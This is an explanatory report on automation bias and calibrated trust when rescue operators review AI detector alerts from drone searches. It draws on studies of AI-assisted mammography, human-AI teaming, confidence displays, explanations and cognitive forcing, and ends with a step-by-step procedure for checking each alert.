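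Both results can be true. The laboratory experiment measured what happens when the software is wrong, so the software gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 mammograms to provide enough cases. The trial measured the total effect of software that was usually right. Skitka's students likewise scored better overall with their aid, but much worse on the events where it failed. Whether a drone detector would help depends on how often it fails, and detectors that find about half the people in new terrain fail very often.

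Screening also has a safeguard that most drone searches lack. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, including those the software rated low risk. In a drone search, the software saves time largely because people don't look at unflagged images. Rescuers could come closer to the Swedish method by looking at every image once and having a second person check the flagged ones, but this would save time only if they now look at everything twice.

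Mammograms are also more predictable than drone images. They show the same part of the body from standard angles, in controlled conditions, whereas a drone team may fly over snow one week and forest the next. Cancer was also about 20 times as common in the trial as a hiker is in a drone survey. Around 7 in 1,000 women had a cancer that showed up at screening or before the next one, compared with one image in 3,000 that shows a hiker.

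Hospitals can count their misses because most interval cancers eventually cause symptoms and end up in medical records. This lets them notice when a new system overlooks more cancers and adjust it. A rescue service learns about a miss only if someone later finds the person in a place the drone had already photographed, and somebody then goes back to check the images.

Mammography screening is also repeated, with most women in Sweden invited every 1.5 to 2 years (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). Radiologists may therefore catch a slow-growing cancer at the next visit if they overlooked it at the last. By contrast, when a drone survey finds no one, the coordinator is likely to send the ground teams to another sector.

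## When operators should accept a machine conclusion

Operators accept a machine's conclusion when they send a team to a spot the software has marked, or when they report a sector as searched because the software raised no alert there. Either can be the right decision. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability in the current conditions, so an operator with calibrated trust relies on the detector over a bare hillside and looks more closely once the drone reaches the trees.

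### Reliability, trust and use

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, treat trust as an attitude. It is the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Using the system is behavior, and it doesn't always follow from trust. A crew may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on, while an operator with 2,000 images to get through may follow a detector without trusting it much. Reliability is a fact about the software, whatever anyone thinks of it. Each needs its own measurement:

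- **Reliability:** Researchers run the software on images where they know who is present, and count hits, misses and false alarms.
- **Trust:** Operators rate the system on a questionnaire.
- **Use:** Researchers record how often operators accept correct conclusions and how often they accept wrong ones.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines good use as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. In this research, both terms apply whether the system gives an alert or stays silent.

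Lee and See give examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Trust can also change too little when reliability changes, which Lee and See call poor resolution. For example, an operator's trust might barely drop when the detector's hit rate falls from 90 percent on open ground to 45 percent in a forest. Specificity is how well trust is matched to particular parts of the system and particular times. An operator might reasonably trust a detector's boxes but not the position of its map pins, or trust thermal alerts at dawn but not after the sun has warmed the rocks.

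A high trust rating is weak evidence of safety if the software made no mistakes during the trial. If two operators each receive 20 correct alerts, one might examine every picture while the other accepts every alert without looking, yet both could accept all 20 and rate their trust at 6 out of 7. If the researchers then add ten wrong alerts, the first operator might reject eight and the second none. Without the wrong alerts, the researchers could not have seen this difference. The high trust score that Saha and colleagues reported for their assistant is hard to interpret for this reason.

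### When a person and a machine beat the better of the two

An operator who could always tell the software's good conclusions from its bad ones would do better than either the software alone or an operator working without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

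The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with tasks from one experiment, which used the same setup and an equally accurate AI each time:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
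|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis, is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

Two years later, an update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern. They used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real. But effects varied widely between experiments, and neither average can predict what would happen in a drone search.

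The detector in the Croatian image experiment could not have been used alone, because most of its boxes were false and no rescue service could send a team to each one. This differs from the hotel reviews, even though the detector marked more of the missing people than participants found with its help. In new terrain, where detectors find far fewer people, the person is probably the better searcher. As with the bird pictures, the combination could then do better than either alone, as long as the person keeps searching.

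### Confidence displays

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that push people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that tell them more about the system, for example by explaining its output or showing its confidence level. A confidence figure beside an alert is probably the least demanding remedy, because the operator can read it in about a second.

An alert's confidence figure is calibrated if 80 percent of the alerts marked "80 percent" are real. Detector scores are usually far from calibrated. In the earlier example of 3,000 images, only 1.5 percent of the alerts were real, so an average displayed confidence of 80 percent would be more than fifty times too high.

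Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how inaccurate AI confidence figures affect people's decisions. They asked 126 people which of three cities a photo showed. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in every group, but the average confidence it displayed differed between groups.

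| Average result | Confidence too low (60%) | Confidence correct (70%) | Confidence too high (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy, in percentage points | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Noticed that the confidence was wrong | 29% | – | 26% |

When the figures were too high, the rate at which people adopted bad advice rose from 28 to 41 percent. The groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

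In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants during practice whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave feedback on every answer. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now noticed the miscalibration. But they lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of its good advice. Final results did not improve significantly. Warning people that the AI's confidence levels are wrong is therefore a poor substitute for correcting them.

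A rescue service could correct the software's confidence figures by recording past alerts and showing how often similar ones turned out to be real. This would take many flights, since real finds are rare, and the corrected figures would apply only to similar terrain. Confidence figures also can't help with a hiker the software has missed, because there is no alert.

### Explanations

Researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark tested explanations with eight people, five of them from the Danish Emergency Management Agency. Five simulated drones raised either 6 or 14 alerts a minute. Participants opened each picture and decided whether to have someone inspect the object or ignore it. In half the sessions, the screen also showed the type of object, its colors and the software's confidence.

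The explanations made no clear difference to speed. Participants averaged 3.7 seconds per alert with them and 3.8 without. Workload on a shortened NASA-TLX was 48.5 with explanations and 54.2 without, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.063). Participants ignored 48 percent of the objects that the researchers thought deserved inspection, and they possibly made this mistake more often with explanations (p = 0.052). All eight participants still preferred having the explanations.

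One participant reported relying quite a bit on the confidence score. But the score showed only how sure the software was that an object was, for example, clothing, not whether the clothing matched the missing person's. The trial had eight participants, and the researchers chose the correct answers themselves, so it cannot settle whether explanations do harm. It does show that operators can like an aid, and perhaps find the work lighter, without making better decisions.

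Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) included wrong explanations in their study, *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. They showed 90-second recordings of simulated searches to 78 online workers, who each watched one, and to seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person, announced a detection and began to follow the object. Five of the seven people with drone experience believed a person was there. The online workers correctly answered 23 percent of the questions about this recording, compared with 62.5 percent for a recording in which a drone correctly reported mist.

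Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment can't show this because it had no recordings without explanations for comparison. It does show that people, including those who fly drones, accept wrong explanations.

When two drones reported events at once, 64 percent of the online workers understood both events from short explanations and 48 percent from detailed ones. With an average of about 16 people per recording, this difference could be due to chance. Median workload was about the same, at 86 out of 100 with short explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones. In recordings with a single event, it was 66 with short explanations and 72.5 with detailed ones, so the number of events seems to have affected workload more than the amount of text did.

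Larger experiments outside rescue help explain why the results look so mixed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, but did not significantly change the share of wrong advice they rejected, which was 40.0 percent without explanations and 37.7 percent with them.

If explanations make operators more willing to agree with the AI, they would improve the average result whenever the AI is usually right. This may be why the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, although their 2024 analysis found no significant effect. Most drone alerts are false, so the same willingness to agree could waste a ground team's time.

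Explanations work better when they make checking easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit. People followed wrong advice less when the task was hard and the explanation saved them effort. When the explanation was hard to understand, they used it less and overrelied more. A bonus for good performance also reduced overreliance. An operator can check an outline around a supposed arm and leg in a second or two. A paragraph on why the software classified a shape as a person takes longer to read, and the operator still has to look at the picture.

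### Judging before seeing the answer

Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's conclusion. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in each. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but it misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the pictures.

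Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it or give their own answer first. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing.

| Average result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
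| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve either. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent when the AI was right, which canceled out the gain when it was wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people judge first over a simple delay.

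Forcing made little difference to workload. Participants rated the difficulty at 2.84 out of 5 with forcing and 2.86 without it, though they found the forcing designs more complex. They also handled the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a rescue service that let its operators choose the most pleasant design might pick the wrong one. Operators might also skip the step if it were optional. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a review of more than 100 studies in which people across many tasks preferred to avoid mental effort.

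For drone alerts, the operator could judge first by viewing each picture for five seconds without its box or label, which adds five minutes over 60 alerts. But the operator would still know that the software had found something, because only pictures with alerts open. Mixing in some pictures without alerts would make the judgment more independent, but the operator would have more pictures to check. It would also help the operator find a few of the people the software had missed. Finding all of them would require judging all 3,000 images first, which is the 150-minute search the software was meant to replace.

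### The picture beside the words

A written summary can be fluent but wrong. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested vision-language models by removing an object from an image and asking about it. The models often answered confidently that the object was there, apparently because the rest of the scene made it likely. Similarly, a model might wrongly report a person beside a tent because people are usually found near tents.

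*Believing without Seeing* (2025) cites several studies in which plausible explanations led people to accept inaccurate predictions. It also reports that showing users a score for the quality of each explanation can reduce overreliance. One of its scores measures how faithfully the explanation describes the image. Like a confidence figure, such a score helps only if it is accurate.

Showing the source image lets the operator check the machine's conclusion directly. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, describe a similar arrangement for operators who guard airports and other sites against drones. The latest camera frame, a short history of the object's movement and its radio signals appear together beside the alert. They report that operators verified alerts faster and more confidently because they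 no longer had to switch between tabs. Their evidence comes from operational trials without a controlled comparison, and they don't report verification times. They propose measuring the time from an alert to its verification, which rescue trials could also do.

An image helps operators catch an error in the text only if it is clear enough to show the error. In the recording with the falsely identified person, 81 percent of the online workers looked at the drone's video or wanted to, and most were still misled. Ten comments about this recording mentioned trouble recognizing objects in the video. When two events happened at once, only about 20 percent looked at both videos.

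Agrawal and Cleland-Huang put still frames beside the text to reduce this switching, but in some recordings they showed the detailed box only when the drone's confidence was low. The operator would then have less to check when the drone's confidence was high but its conclusion was wrong. A rescue display should attach the image to every alert, at full resolution and with the surrounding ground included, because a tight crop chosen by the software leaves out anything the software failed to detect.

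### Training with machine errors

Operators seldom find out whom the detector missed in a real search, so they have to learn about its misses in training. In an exercise, volunteers can lie, sit and hide in known places while the drone flies over. The crew then checks which volunteers the detector detected and looks at the images of those it missed.

In the closest test of such training, the second experiment by Li and colleagues, feedback taught people that the AI's confidence was wrong, but they became too suspicious of its answers. Lee and See's idea of specificity suggests that teaching trainees where the detector fails could limit this. For instance, they might learn that it works on grass but misses people under branches. A general warning that it makes mistakes gives them no reason to treat one picture differently from another. No experiment described here has tested this kind of training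 with rescue operators.

The same exercise can also quickly check the detector's reliability. Suppose a crew wants to know whether its detector finds 90 percent of people in the local terrain or only 45 percent. The crew could place ten volunteers and treat the detector as weak if it finds six or fewer. A detector with a 90 percent rate would fail this test about 1 percent of the time, and one with a 45 percent rate would pass about 10 percent of the time. These odds hold only if the ten detections are independent, so the volunteers should differ in clothing, posture and cover. The exercise takes an afternoon but adds nothing to the operator's workload during a search.

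### A second person for the unflagged images

None of the remedies above reliably finds a person the software has missed. Someone has to look at the images the software didn't flag, and one option is to assign a second person to do only that.

Adding a second crew member did not help in Skitka's experiment, but both people shared the monitoring, which is different from giving each person a separate part of the search. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing work between people and AI was associated with better results than people achieved alone, and better results than whichever of the two did better alone. They caution that this finding is exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. In their 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 standard deviations could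 have been due to chance.

In the earlier example of a search under trees, a full residual search raised the chance of a find from 65 to 85 percent. If a second person does that search while the operator checks the alerts, the team finishes in about the time one person would need without software. If two people without software each viewed every image and each found 70 percent of hikers, together they would find up to 91 percent, but with almost twice the combined work. The 85 and 91 percent figures are both optimistic, because a hiker who is hard for the software or one person to detect is usually hard for the next person too.

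The second viewer should see the pictures without boxes, to avoid attentional tunneling, and should take regular breaks. This leaves the team with one fewer person to search on foot. If it can't spare anyone, the second viewer can check only pictures of ground where the detector is weak.

### One alert, from pin to decision

Suppose a drone is flying a lane 100 meters up at 3 meters per second when a red pin appears, labeled "person lying down, 82 percent." The software has already saved the image and its position. The times below are estimates.

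1. **0 to 5 seconds:** The operator stops the drone and opens the whole picture with the label hidden. Is there a person, and is the size right for this height (about 20 pixels long in the thermal image)?
2. **5 to 8 seconds:** The operator reveals the label and compares it with that first judgment and with the description of the missing hiker.
3. **8 to 15 seconds:** The operator checks the other camera and a few earlier frames. A warm shape that is plainly a boulder in the color picture can go. If the color picture shows only branches, the alert stays open.
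4. **15 seconds to 2 minutes:** If there is still doubt, the operator flies closer and looks from two more sides.
5. **Decision:** The operator sends a team to the coordinates, dismisses the alert or records it as unresolved. The drone then resumes its lane where it stopped, so that the detour leaves no gap.

The operator looks at the picture before the label because the label could influence their judgment. They check the other camera before flying closer because this takes seconds and can settle many cases. Stopping the drone uses battery, but otherwise it would fly 45 meters in the first 15 seconds with nobody watching the live picture.

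One look should rarely be enough to send a team, as some invented odds show. In the earlier example, about 1 alert in 67 was real. Suppose that after the first 15 seconds the operator keeps 95 percent of real alerts and 10 percent of false ones. Each remaining alert then has about a 1 in 8 chance of being the hiker, which easily justifies two minutes of flying for a closer look. If the operator then keeps 95 percent of the remaining real alerts but only 5 percent of the false ones, the chance rises to about 73 percent, and the team should go.

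For 60 alerts, this procedure requires about 15 minutes for the first checks, about 14 minutes for seven closer looks, and about one trip on foot. A rock shaped like a sleeping person could pass both checks, so the real odds would be somewhat worse.

This calculation does not use the 82 percent score on the label. The operator can use the detector's scores to decide which alert to open first, but can use them to decide whether to believe an alert only if someone has compared the scores with past finds.

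Operators must also decide whether to accept the software's conclusion that nobody is there. Suppose the coordinator thought there was a 50 percent chance that the hiker was in this sector, and the search found no one. On open ground, where the search in the earlier example had an 87.5 percent chance of finding a hiker who was there, the chance that the hiker is still in the sector falls to 11 percent. Under trees, if the operator checked little besides the alerts, it falls only to 26 percent. Having a second person check the unflagged images would lower it to 13 percent. To compare this sector with the others, the coordinator needs the operator to report how thoroughly someone checked the unflagged images.
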